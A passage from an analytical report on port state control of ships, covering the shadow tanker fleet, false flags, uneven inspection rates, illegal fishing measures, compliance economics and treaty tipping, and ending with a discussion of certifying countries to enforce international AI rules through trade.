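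Governments argued that events beyond their control had made it impossible to comply, a defence known as force majeure. The ILO's expert committee rejected this in December 2020. It accepted that the defence might have been valid at first, but said that ten months was long enough to find a solution and that conditions on some ships could amount to forced labour. The committee's findings are not binding, and the ports that ignored them paid no financial penalty.

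That same month the Paris MoU told its members that if a crew couldn't go home from one port, they should consider sending the ship to another port where the crew could. LeClercq reads this as permission to break the rules. But inspectors have no power over border officials, so the guidance may have been an attempt to get crews home another way. Either way, the Paris MoU did nothing to punish ports for breaking the convention, though it detains ships for doing so.

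A port state can put pressure on other ports. The US Coast Guard visits foreign ports to check their security, and can refuse entry to a ship if any of its last five ports of call fell short. Ships then have a reason to avoid that port, which loses business. LeClercq argues that the United States could have used the same method to get seafarers home. But it had little standing, since it has never ratified the labour convention and itself makes it hard for foreign crews to come ashore.

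LeClercq's argument that voluntary enforcement is unreliable seems right for the pandemic, though a global emergency is a severe test of any agreement. It applies less well to routine inspections in the EU, where member states are legally required to inspect foreign ships. Even there, inspections cover only what the shipowner owes the crew. If a port keeps a sick or exhausted seafarer on board, the flag state can protest, but it has no power over the port equivalent to detaining a ship.

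## Which ships escape port state control?

Ships escape port state control in four main ways. Some never enter a port where officers would inspect them. Some fly a flag that no state gave them, and others trade through ports with lenient inspectors. Because port state control covers only foreign ships, a ship can also escape by taking the flag of the country whose ports it uses, as some fishing vessels have done.

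### Ships that never call

A tanker carrying crude oil from near St Petersburg to India sails past Denmark, the Netherlands, Britain and France without having to stop in any of them. Port officers in those countries therefore won't go aboard to check whether its hull is rusting or its insurance is worthless.

The tankers that do call at European ports are in fairly good condition. In 2025, Paris MoU officers detained oil tankers in 2.7 per cent of inspections, compared with 4.2 per cent for all ships. This is weak evidence about tankers in general, because owners of the worst ones have good reason to keep them away from these ports.

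Many of the tankers that stay away belong to the shadow fleet, a group of ships, mostly old tankers, that carry sanctioned cargo and avoid normal oversight. Iran and North Korea have used such ships for 15 to 20 years, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. The fleet grew dramatically after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western governments barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian oil sold above a set price.

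Estimates of the shadow fleet's size vary. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) puts it at about 1,000 tankers worldwide, or 15 to 20 per cent of the global tanker fleet. The insurer Allianz estimated about 600, or roughly 17 per cent, so the two must be measuring the global fleet differently. Far fewer work for Russia in any one month. *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), a monthly count by the KSE Institute in Kyiv, identified 184 in October 2026. They carried 3.6 million barrels a day, two-thirds of Russia's seaborne oil exports, and 93 per cent of the ships were more than 15 years old.

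These ships do use ports. They load in Russia, and China and India are the main known destinations, though KSE Institute could not identify the destination of 47 per cent of shipments. All three countries belong to regional inspection arrangements, so their officers have the power to detain a neglected tanker. But a government that wants the oil has less reason to hold up the ship that brings it.

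Most of the danger from ships that escape port state control falls on the coasts they pass between ports. The *Caroline Bezengi*, a tanker built in 2001, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude, about three and a half times as much oil as the *Erika* carried. FleetLeaks estimates the clean-up cost at $200 million to $500 million. The registered owner had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry for fraud, and no insurer had come forward to pay.

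### What coastal states have tried

A coastal state has much weaker powers over a passing ship than over one in port. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters, and they don't lose it by being old or badly insured. On the high seas, normally only the flag state has jurisdiction over a ship.

As a first step, Britain and its Nordic and Baltic partners began in late 2024 to ask suspicious tankers for proof of insurance as they passed. Britain had challenged 343 ships by July 2025, about 40 a month. Replies are voluntary, and RUSI finds that the scheme works on ships that depend on access to European ports. Other ships can ignore the request or take another route. In August 2025 the *Blue*, a sanctioned tanker taking Russian crude to India, took a route past Ireland, apparently to avoid the checks in the English Channel. The EU had added a mandatory reporting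 system in April 2025.

Under the Law of the Sea Convention, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship has no nationality. A stateless ship has no flag state to object. In April 2025, Estonia detained the *Kiwala*, a tanker flying the flag of Djibouti. Estonia treated the ship as stateless because Djibouti said it had never registered it.

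European navies have since made such checks a regular practice. By the end of August 2026, EU naval operations had boarded six suspected shadow tankers within a few months (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). But proving that a ship is stateless doesn't settle what to do with it. EU forces boarded the *Soufia1* in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it had no nationality, then released it (gCaptain, *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026).

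Britain went further in June 2026, when its commandos boarded the *Smyrtos*, a sanctioned Cameroonian-flagged tanker, in the English Channel. Prosecutors charged the captain with breaking sanctions. Britain has sanctioned almost 600 such ships, according to MarineLink's *UK Charges Captain of Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026). More than five months after the boarding, the *Smyrtos* was still anchored off southern England with over 113,000 tonnes of oil on board, according to Schuler's *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil* (2026).

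Seizing ships at sea is a much more awkward way to control them than detaining them in port. An owner whose ship is detained in Antwerp pays for the delay and can end it by making repairs. A government that seizes an old, loaded tanker at sea has to look after the ship and its oil, possibly for months, so it can't easily seize hundreds more.

It also risks a confrontation. Russia has sent a fighter jet to protect one tanker and a missile-armed corvette to escort two others, and has detained the *Green Admire*, a Greek-owned tanker, as it left an Estonian port.

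### Ships with no real flag

A ship flies a false flag if it claims the flag of a state that never registered it. The operator may have forged the certificate or bought it from a fraudulent registry that has no authority from the state. A study by the maritime data company Windward, which RUSI cites, found that nearly 40 per cent of tankers linked to Iran used false flags. Some operators also carry false insurance papers. Ro Marine, a sham insurer based in Norway, issued oil tankers insurance papers that were not backed by any money.

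If a ship flies a false flag, port officers have no flag state to notify of a detention, to approve a voyage to a repair yard or to vouch for the ship before it returns from a ban. But a false flag is risky in a well-run port, because an officer can ask the supposed flag state whether the ship is registered there. It is more useful to a ship that stays at sea, where it may discourage a navy from boarding.

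Operators can also get genuine flags from states that don't check closely. After Liberia deregistered tankers owned by Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, the tankers quickly moved to Gabon's register. Intershipping Services, a private company in the United Arab Emirates, ran that register, which by 2024 was the fastest-growing in the world by tonnage. Britain and the EU sanctioned the company in July 2025.

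Other small registers offer the same service. KSE Institute counted 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty of them came from the registers of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and twelve have already left, mostly for Russia's register. All but one of the 41 were under sanctions somewhere, which the register could have found by checking public sanctions lists.

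### Unable or unwilling?

The Marshall Islands and Liberia have largely shown that a small state can control ships that never visit it, which critics of open registries used to doubt. They work through offices in major shipping centres and reputable classification societies, and they can strike off bad ships. The shipping journal *Lloyd's List* uses the term "flags of deceit" for the registers that now shelter the shadow fleet. These registers present a different problem, because some of them seem unwilling to control their ships.

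The difference could matter in law. International law bars other states from interfering with a ship on the high seas partly because the ship's flag state is supposed to regulate it. One argument is that a flag state that plainly refuses to do so loses the right to exclude them. The ship's registration would remain valid, but other states could refuse to recognise the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction and enforce the rules themselves.

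The main obstacle is the 1999 *Saiga* judgment, in which the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused to let other states challenge a ship's registration because of its weak link to the flag state. The reply is that the tribunal confused whether a registration is valid with whether other states must respect the exclusive control over the ship that registration normally gives the flag state.

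States have refused that respect before. In 1826, for example, Britain authorised the seizure of armed merchant ships under the Greek flag because the Greek authorities could not stop their attacks. But the British order described those authorities as willing but unable to stop the attacks, so it is an awkward precedent for a test based on unwillingness.

Unwillingness is also hard to prove. A government that has handed its register to a foreign company may not know which ships it has taken on, so other states have reason to send it evidence and talk to its ministers before boarding any ships. Some governments have little to lose by cooperating. About 50 ageing tankers in the Russian trade joined the Cook Islands register in 2024, yet the government expected only NZ$66,000 a year from the whole register. Comoros has taken back the power to issue certificates, which private operators had held.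 Panama has removed more than 650 ships from its register since 2019, according to RUSI, though many ships expelled from one register soon join another.

The argument seems reasonable for a register that has clearly built its business on sanctioned tankers, but a hostile navy could make the same accusation against any flag it disliked. When the EU boards ships to verify their flags, it relies on the narrower and safer ground that a ship may have no nationality.

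### The move to the Russian flag

Pressure on false and permissive flags has led shadow tankers to switch to the Russian flag. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that the number of shadow tankers under false flags fell from 120 to 48 in a year, while the number of Russian-flagged shadow tankers delivering Russian oil in a month rose from 22 to 50. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026) reports that the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, an independent research group, counted 107 tankers that had moved to the Russian flag since the start of 2025, enlarging Russia's register by 36 per cent.

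*Two Fleets, One Market* (2026), by the Estonian think tank International Centre for Defence and Security, treats this as a gain because governments can direct their pressure at a short list of Russian institutions instead of a thousand anonymous ships. Sanctions cut the ships off from ordinary insurers and surveyors, and as the remaining private substitutes disappear, operators have to turn to the Russian state. Russia's classification society now certifies 43.8 per cent of the fleet, and about nine in ten of those ships came to it only after they were sanctioned.

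A Russian flag makes it clearer who is responsible for a ship, but it doesn't get an inspector aboard. A Russian-flagged tanker isn't stateless, so a navy can't board it on that ground, and Russia is far more likely than Cameroon to send a warship to protect it. Paris MoU officers carried out 83 inspections of Russian-flagged ships from 2023 to 2025, but only four of them in 2025. EU sanctions have barred most of these ships from EU ports since 2022. Their owners lose trade as a result, but nobody in those ports checks the ships' lifeboats.

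### Ports with lenient inspectors

Shadow tankers load more than a third of their oil at Russia's Baltic ports, which have been outside the Paris system since the Paris authorities suspended Russia's membership on 20 May 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia still belongs to the Tokyo and Black Sea arrangements. It built the Black Sea inspection database, and in 2025 it carried out 1,627 inspections in the region, more than any other member, according to the Black Sea MoU's *Port State Control in the Black Sea Region*.

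Russian officers detained ships at a higher rate than the Black Sea average, so the published figures don't show that they are lenient in general, even though Russia has an obvious interest in keeping old tankers moving.

That average was 6.78 per cent in 2025, more than double the 3.17 per cent of 2021 and well above the Paris rate. As with the Paris figures, a high rate could be due to strict officers as well as bad ships, though many of the ships are certainly old. Ships more than 35 years old accounted for 18 per cent of inspections, and officers detained the ship in 15 per cent of those.

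The average also hides enormous differences between neighbours:

| Port state | Detentions per 100 inspections, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Türkiye | 22.1 |
| Georgia | 1.9 |
| Ukraine | 0 |
| Whole region | 6.8 |

Ukraine's officers detained no ships in 1,560 inspections. The war probably explains this, since Ukraine needs ships to carry its exports, and holding one in a port under attack would endanger its crew. Without Ukraine's inspections, the regional detention rate would be about 9.8 per cent. The difference between Türkiye and Georgia is harder to explain. Their ports may attract different ships, but Türkiye's detention rate is more than eleven times Georgia's, so their officers likely also apply different standards. If so, owners of poorly maintained freighters have good reason to choose Georgian ports over Turkish ones when the cargo allows it.

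A ship banned from the Paris region can still trade with Türkiye, Georgia, Ukraine and Russia. The Black Sea committee has only recently set up a group to strengthen its procedures for ships that sail while detained or don't go to the agreed repair port.

### What fishing vessels did when ports closed

Fishing provides better evidence of how ships respond to stricter ports, because the rules are recent, states adopted them at different times, and satellites tracked the vessels. Researchers estimate that at least one in five fish caught worldwide is taken illegally, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *despite progress illegal catch continues to reach the market* (2023). Nearly all of this fish must pass through a port before it is sold.

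The Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, is the first binding treaty aimed specifically at illegal fishing. Each party names the ports that foreign fishing vessels may use, inspects vessels there to a common standard, and refuses entry to those it suspects of fishing illegally. Since 2023 the parties have had a global system for exchanging information. Serdy doubts that every party is still free to close its ports, and expected many flag states to stay out of the agreement. By September 2025 it had 84 parties, counting the EU as one.

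*Leveraging port state measures to combat illegal, unreported, and unregulated fishing* (Selig, Wabnitz and colleagues, 2025) compared vessels' behaviour in the five years before and after the agreement took effect. It used satellite tracks of vessels larger than 300 gross tons that fished on the high seas, and estimated each catch from the vessel's engine power and the hours it spent fishing.

Between 2016 and 2021, the average distance a vessel had to travel to land its catch in a non-party's port nearly doubled. The share of the estimated catch landed in parties' ports also doubled, according to Stanford Center for Ocean Solutions' *More scrutiny of domestic fishing fleets at ports*.

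The longer distance puts pressure on captains, because every extra day at sea costs fuel and wages and leaves less time for fishing. A captain who wants to avoid inspection can still divert to a more distant port, and a valuable illegal catch may be worth the trip. Whether it is depends on how many ports have joined, since each new party makes the detour longer.

Both results could have occurred without many captains changing ports. When a state joins, the nearest non-party port is farther away even if no vessel moves, and all the fish that foreign and domestic vessels already land in that state starts to count as landed in a party's port. The study is therefore stronger evidence that ships had fewer opportunities to escape controls than that illegal fishing fell.

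Illegal fishers have adapted to enforcement before. Illegal fishing for toothfish, a valuable Southern Ocean fish, fell substantially between 1995 and 2009, according to *Adapting to Regional Enforcement*. But as Britain, France and Australia patrolled their waters more closely, the illegal boats moved east and south and onto the high seas. They also switched to the flags of states with weaker governments.

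Pew Charitable Trusts, which campaigns for the agreement, finds in *Port State Measures Agreement Implementation Improves* (2026) that the risk of illegal fish reaching port has fallen steadily among parties since 2017. The risk remains higher among non-parties, and high-risk vessels still favour ports with weak controls. But it has fallen among non-parties too, which suggests that the agreement didn't merely move the problem to their ports. A likely reason for that fall is that regional fisheries bodies adopted similar rules for their own members. Thirteen of the largest have now done so, according to Pew's *1 international treaty has helped fight illegal fishing for a decade* (2026).

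### Vessels that become domestic

The agreement's inspections apply to foreign vessels, which make a shrinking share of port visits. Among the high-seas vessels that Selig and colleagues tracked, domestic vessels made 45 per cent of port visits in 2015 and 66 per cent in 2021. The share of the estimated catch landed in the vessel's own flag state rose from 31 per cent in 2016 to 46 per cent in 2021.

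Some of this may have been temporary, because the pandemic disrupted foreign vessels' visits to ports. Traffic at Majuro in the Marshall Islands, one of the world's busiest fishing ports, collapsed and later recovered. But some vessels did switch to domestic flags. After the agreement took effect, visits to parties' ports by such vessels rose by 30 per cent, according to Selig and colleagues.

They describe three ways to use a domestic flag to avoid the inspections:

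- A vessel takes the flag of the country where it plans to land its catch.
- A fishing vessel passes its catch to a transport ship at sea, and both fly the flag of the landing port.
- A vessel registers in an overseas territory of the port state, which treats it as domestic.

A company may reflag a vessel to gain access to national fishing grounds rather than to fish illegally. A state that takes its duties seriously also has more power over its own vessels than over foreign ones. Article 20 of the agreement requires parties to apply measures to their own vessels that are as effective as those for foreign vessels, but it doesn't require the same inspections. A government that is strict with foreign vessels and lenient with its own can therefore claim to comply while giving its fleet a competitive advantage.

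China became the 82nd party to the agreement on 16 April 2025, according to Dialogue Earth's *China joins major treaty to curb illegal fishing*, more than three years after the period Selig and colleagues studied. Foreign vessels can no longer use its long coastline to land fish outside the agreement. China also has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet, and only Chinese officials can decide how closely to inspect the catch those vessels land at home.

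## How many ports must take part before compliance pays?

A shipowner who cares only about money will follow a safety rule if breaking it would cost more than following it. The cost of breaking it depends on how likely officers are to find the faults and how much the owner loses if they do. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose keeping a ship up to standard costs $400,000 a year. Suppose also that officers have a 0.6 chance of inspecting the ship in any year, and that an inspection has a 0.8 chance of finding the faults. The chance that they catch an owner who skips the work that year is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

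If the officers only detain the ship, and the detention costs $300,000, the expected loss is 0.48 × $300,000 = $144,000. Cheating saves the owner $400,000, so it pays.

Now suppose a group of ports excludes the ship for a year instead of detaining it. The ship earns $2 million a year before the cost of the safety work, half of it from trade with those ports. Exclusion would cost the owner $1 million, so the expected loss is $480,000, and compliance pays.

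The break-even point is the share of the ship's profit at which the expected loss equals the cost of compliance. Here that is $400,000 ÷ (0.48 × $2 million), or about 42 per cent. If the ports control less of the ship's trade than that, a purely commercial owner will cheat. Changing one assumption at a time can move the threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Break-even share |
|---|---|
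| None | 42% |
| The owner also pays for a $300,000 detention | 27% |
| Compliance costs $200,000 | 21% |
| Inspections find the faults only half the time | 67% |
| The ship can earn back half of the lost profit on other routes | 83% |
| A slump halves the ship's profit | 83% |
| Exclusion lasts three months | No share is enough |

The last row matters because a first ban from the Paris region can be as short as three months and usually follows several detentions. For an owner like this one, the detentions and the threat of longer bans probably matter more than the first ban.

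### How realistic are the numbers?

*Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations* (Crist, 2003), written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated what shipowners spent on following environmental rules. Compliance might cost about $273,700 a year for an old, poorly maintained supertanker and $142,700 for a large bulk carrier in similar condition. These figures are old and leave out safety and crew costs, so a total of $400,000 a year is plausible.

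Crist argues that a fine should at least equal the costs the owner avoided. That minimum is too low unless officers catch every offender. With a 0.48 chance of getting caught, the penalty has to be more than twice the saving, or about $833,000 in the example. Few detentions are likely to cost that much. Bloor (2003), in *Problems of Global Governance*, mentions a ship that Britain held for 18 weeks, which cost its operator at least £100,000.

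A 0.8 chance of finding the faults looks optimistic for some ports. Bloor accompanied British officers on 33 inspections and also describes the *Agios Athanasius*, a 23-year-old bulk carrier that Britain detained in July 2003 with 23 deficiencies. In ten earlier inspections, mostly in Spain and Piraeus, officers had recorded only one deficiency. Some of the faults may have been new, but the British inspector found such a clean record hard to believe for a ship of that age.

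Owners may not do this calculation. Bloor suggests that those who send bad ships to well-policed ports either expect officers to miss the faults or don't know how bad their ships are. A bigger penalty should deter owners who expect to escape detection, but it will do less to deter those who don't know about the faults, unless it leads them to check their ships.

### How a rule spreads from port to port

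Suppose the ports that enforce the rule account for 30 per cent of the ship's profit. The expected loss from cheating is $288,000, which is less than the work would cost, so the owner cheats. If another port that accounts for 15 per cent joins them, the expected loss rises to $432,000 and the owner pays for the work. The ship is then in better condition even in ports that haven't adopted the rule. If one of those ports adopts the rule later, it won't lose this ship's business, because the ship already complies.

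In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that each port that adopts a tanker standard increases what owners gain by complying and lowers the next port's cost of adopting it. Once enough ports have joined, the rest have good reason to follow, an effect called tipping.

When more ports take part, the expected loss from cheating can grow faster than their share of trade, because the ship is also more likely to be inspected. In the original example, ports with half of the trade had a 0.6 chance of inspecting the ship. If the ports with the other half joined and had the same chance, independently of the first group, the chance of at least one inspection would be 0.84. If officers still found the faults in 80 per cent of the ships they inspected, and all the ports excluded a ship that was caught, the expected loss would almost triple, from $480,000 to about $1.34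 million.

The double-hull rule spread in this way after the United States adopted it. According to the National Academies' *Economic Impact of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, the largest cost would be replacing old tankers with double-hulled ones. An owner who has already paid for a double hull to trade with the United States doesn't have to pay again when Australia requires one.

MARPOL let flag states give some single-hull tankers extra years of service, but Australia announced that it would turn away tankers with these extensions, according to Steamship Mutual's *Flag / Port States Policy*. A lenient flag state could still keep an old tanker in service, but the tanker could enter fewer ports.

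### Why many treaties attract few members

Tipping is unusual in environmental agreements because a state can often enjoy the benefits without joining. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Barrett, 2016) explains this with a simple model, illustrated below with invented numbers.

Suppose twenty states share a polluted sea. Each can spend $10 million a year on cleanup, and each state's effort is worth $4 million to each of the twenty, including itself. If all took part, each would get $80 million of benefits for $10 million. But a state acting alone would spend $10 million to get $4 million, so none starts.

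A treaty among three states can work, because each member spends $10 million and gets $12 million in benefits. A fourth state would have to spend $10 million to gain another $4 million, so it stays out and gets the $12 million without spending anything. None of the three leaves, because the other two would then get only $8 million each for their $10 million and would stop too. The treaty therefore stays at three members, though all twenty states would be much better off with full membership. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes it as a standard result that, without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries join.

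A trade ban can change the result. Suppose trade with each other state is worth $1 million a year, and members refuse to trade with non-members. Joining still costs a state a net $6 million, because it spends $10 million and gets $4 million back from its own effort.

- With 12 members, a state that stays out loses $12 million of trade. If it joins, it loses $7 million of trade with the remaining outsiders and pays the net cost of $6 million, for a total of $13 million. It stays out.
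- With 13 members, staying out costs $13 million and joining costs $12 million. It joins, and so do the rest.

The tipping point depends on how valuable the trade is. If trade with each partner were worth only $300,000, even a state facing 19 members would rather lose all $5.7 million of it than pay the $6 million.

Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the trade ban turns membership into something close to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what the others are doing. Full membership is then stable, but so is nobody joining. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that tying trade to the supply of a shared good produces a coordination game "at best".

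The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, included a ban of this kind. It barred its parties from trading in those chemicals, or in products containing them, with states outside the treaty. According to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), the parties never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. The treaty also paid poor countries' compliance costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

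Port states don't pay anyone to comply, but their task is easier than the Montreal Protocol's in that they don't have to persuade governments to join. A port needs to change only the shipowner's decision, even if the flag state never joins the convention. The National Academies point out that the burdens of membership can discourage states from joining a convention. The rule of no more favourable treatment helps here by holding ships from non-member states to the same standards.

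### What tipping needs, and when it stalls

Tipping works best when compliance is built into the ship. An owner who fits a double hull to enter Rotterdam still has it at every other port. But a captain can easily stop discharging oil near strict ports and start again elsewhere, so one port's discharge rule does little to improve compliance at the next. This fits Mitchell's finding that tanker owners obeyed equipment rules far better than discharge limits.

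The process also needs a large enough group to start it. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2012) calls this a "tipping set", a group of players who lead all the others to follow when they change what they do. For double hulls, the United States was large enough to start the process alone. A small port that made the same demand would probably have lost tanker traffic without prompting shipowners to build new hulls.

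Even a large group may fail to start it if ships can specialise. In the example, all owners depend equally on the strict ports, but an old tanker might earn only 20 per cent of its profit there. Its owner's expected loss from cheating is then $192,000, less than half the cost of compliance. Such owners may give up the strict ports altogether, so that compliant ships serve those ports and non-compliant ships serve the rest. A lax port then has less reason to adopt the rule, because it would lose the ships that carry its cargo. The shadow fleet's trade with India and China looks much like this.

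The threat of exclusion must also be believable. Barrett (2008) warns that punishments tend to become less credible as they become more severe, and that blunt trade restrictions can provoke retaliation. Port states have an advantage because turning away one bad ship usually costs a port little if another can carry the same cargo. The threat is weaker if other ships are scarce or much more expensive.

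The penalty's effect also depends on who imposes it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in one period was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But it could demand a generous limit for the later period as a condition of joining, so the penalty might have no effect. A shipowner can't negotiate with a port such as Antwerp over the fire doors its ship will need next year.

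Owners and flag states can still try to influence the rules before anyone enforces them. Barrett notes that tougher penalties may lead states to weaken a treaty's requirements. If ports enforced IMO rules more severely, flag states with old fleets would have more reason to oppose strict rules there.

### Why would a port be strict?

McDorman explains that most countries used to be reluctant to make demands on visiting ships because they feared losing too much business to competing ports. Shipping companies also warned that different rules in every country would raise costs and hold back trade. The United States could risk making such demands because of its unusual geographical, economic and political position.

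A port state gets some benefit from inspecting ships, because a tanker that breaks up nearby may pollute the state's beaches, and voters notice. McDorman says that public anger over spills such as the *Exxon Valdez* helped create demand for regional inspection systems, and that the shipping industry was worried about its image. Shipowners who follow the rules also gain when ports stop competitors from undercutting them. But an unsafe ship may have its accident hundreds of miles away, so the port that inspects it gets only part of the benefit.

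Shared inspection targets reduce the risk that a strict port will lose ships to laxer ones. Under the old Paris system, each member promised to inspect at least 25 per cent of the foreign ships that called at its ports. If every member did so, an owner would gain little by sending ships to a different country. But France inspected only 10 per cent in 2001 and 16 per cent in 2002, according to Bloor. This shortfall made France a safer choice for owners of substandard ships and reduced the benefit of strictness elsewhere.

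A target for the number of inspections can also lead officers to inspect the wrong ships. The worst ships take much longer to inspect, so an officer with a quota has a reason to choose the second-worst ship in port. The Paris authorities tried to correct for this by counting an inspection of a high-risk ship as 1.8 units and one of a low-risk ship as 0.8. Bloor didn't see officers avoid obviously bad ships, but attributed this to their professionalism rather than the system.

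The current system of regional shares and compulsory inspections for high-risk ships whose inspection window has closed deals with part of this problem. It can't make every inspection equally thorough, because officers' standards differ from country to country. The make-up of the inspection team is also related to the number of faults and detentions, according to *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (2017). In principle, a port could meet its target and still attract bad ships by inspecting them lightly.

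### Do treaties with penalties work better?

If penalties change behaviour, treaties that include them should do better than those that don't. Hoffman and colleagues tested this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 that reported enough detail, which covered 53 treaties.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what they were meant to. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall. Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help, while arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency did not.

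That supports the idea that penalties matter, but the evidence is fairly weak. States choose which treaties have penalties, and they may include them mainly where they already intend to comply. Those treaties would do better anyway. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement, as Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, so penalties can't be the whole explanation. Studies that looked at the time of signing also found larger effects than those that looked after a treaty had become law. This fits poorly with a theory based on penalties, which usually come later.

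The lack of a detected effect doesn't prove that maritime treaties failed. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers may not have studied some treaties well enough to detect a benefit.

The study is also a poor guide to port state control. It defined enforcement as a specific sanction that a court, committee or other legal authority could impose, such as a fine on a state or expulsion from a treaty body. When Belgian officers detain a ship, they penalise its owner, not the flag state. The study's plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had a broader definition that would fit detention better, because it included measures states use to encourage compliance. Mitchell's comparison of two rules for the same tankers covers far fewer treaties, but it is more direct evidence of what the threat of detention can do.

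## Who has proposed the same for AI, and would trade law allow it?

The most detailed plan for enforcing AI rules through market access, from 2023, would certify countries rather than inspect AI models. World trade law would probably allow some version of it, though perhaps not one as broad as the original. The bigger obstacle is that governments haven't agreed on detailed AI safety rules that countries could enforce through their markets, as port states enforce SOLAS through their ports.

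### A certificate for each country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) addresses a problem much like the one with flags. A country that is strict with its AI developers may lose business to one that isn't, and a badly controlled model can cause harm across borders. The twelve authors, two of them at Microsoft, propose an International AI Organization that would audit how well each state oversees its developers and certify states that meet an agreed minimum. They call this jurisdictional certification. The plan leaves out military and intelligence systems and concentrates on frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time.

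To earn a certificate, a state might have to license:

- the training and release of any model that takes more than a set amount of computation to build, for example 10²⁴ operations
- the companies that train such models, which would have to show that their systems were secure and that they had followed the rules in the past
- data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

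A state without the expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

Members would enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state. Read literally, the ban would let customs officers turn away a car because its maker had designed the brakes with a model from an uncertified state. Members could also stop exporting specialised AI chips to uncertified states. Each member, rather than the organisation, would impose these restrictions under its own national law, as in port state control.

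### Making leniency expensive

Trade bans are hard to sustain because each state would prefer to leave enforcement to the others. If a state shuts out a cheap and useful foreign model, its businesses complain and a powerful government may retaliate, while everyone shares the added safety.

Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the bans a condition of certification, after some time to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member's businesses would gain $1 billion a year from an uncertified foreign model, and that the member sells $5 billion of AI products a year to other members. If it lets the model in, it loses its certificate and the other members must stop buying from it, so it risks $5 billion of sales to gain $1 billion. This reverses the usual free-rider problem, because members who want to avoid enforcement would have to act together to change the rules.

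The condition would put less pressure on countries that sell little AI, including many that import it. These countries would mainly risk losing their supply of chips and their exports of other goods made with AI.

Trager and colleagues say that a duty to enforce has worked well in some parts of maritime regulation. The nearest equivalent is the rule of no more favourable treatment, which requires a treaty's parties to hold non-parties' ships to its standards. Their proposal is much harsher than this rule, though. When France fell short of its inspection target, other ports had no power to turn French ships away in response.

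The harshness also makes the agreement fragile. Suppose a small member does $60 million of AI trade a year with the largest member and $40 million with all the others together. If the largest member leaves, the small one must give up the $60 million or lose its certificate and the $40 million. It has good reason to leave too, which gives the remaining members less reason to stay. Trager and colleagues warn that the exit of a key state could set off a cascade that would weaken the agreement to one with voluntary enforcement, or end it altogether.

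They suggest that a smaller group of states could start and let others join later. That would be quicker, and states that trust each other would share more information, but outsiders would have less reason to see the standards as legitimate.

### Inspect the ship, judge the regulator or list the country?

The proposal borrows from shipping, aviation and the control of money laundering, which use outside pressure in quite different ways.

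The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits each state's supervision of aviation and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own programme, the International Aviation Safety Assessment, to judge whether a foreign government can hold its airlines to ICAO standards. The programme does not assess individual airlines. If the government falls short, the FAA can prohibit that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

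The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded to combat money laundering, also judges states. Its assessors check whether a country's laws meet 40 recommendations and whether its authorities achieve eleven practical outcomes. FATF puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list, and banks elsewhere then become more careful about doing business there.

| | Port state control | US aviation assessment | FATF |
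|---|---|---|---|
| What officials examine | The ship | The foreign regulator | A country's laws and their results |
| What they can catch | A neglected ship under a good flag | A government that can't supervise its airlines | Good laws that nobody applies |
| What they can miss | Conduct at sea, and ships that never call | A careless airline under a competent regulator | A crooked bank in a well-rated country |
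| Who bears the penalty | The ship's owner | All the country's airlines | Anyone who does business there |

Jurisdictional certification is closer to the two systems on the right than to port state control. Nobody would examine a model at the border. A developer's access to foreign markets would depend on whether its state was certified, not on how careful the developer was.

Trager and colleagues have good reason to leave close inspection to each state's own regulator, because fewer secrets then cross borders. Inspectors who examined a frontier model closely enough to judge its safety might learn how to build one, and governments would fear that rivals were using inspections to steal secrets.

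But port state control developed because other countries couldn't rely on flag states and the surveyors who worked for them. Under this proposal, the home regulator would do the flag state's job, and the main check on it would be an audit. An audit can be a weak condition. In shipping, a flag state can meet the Paris region's audit requirement even with a bad report.

The auditors would also judge far fewer states, and more powerful ones. The Paris authorities can put Cameroon on the Black List without much disruption to trade. Most of the strongest AI models come from the United States and China, and refusing either country a certificate would be a far bigger decision.

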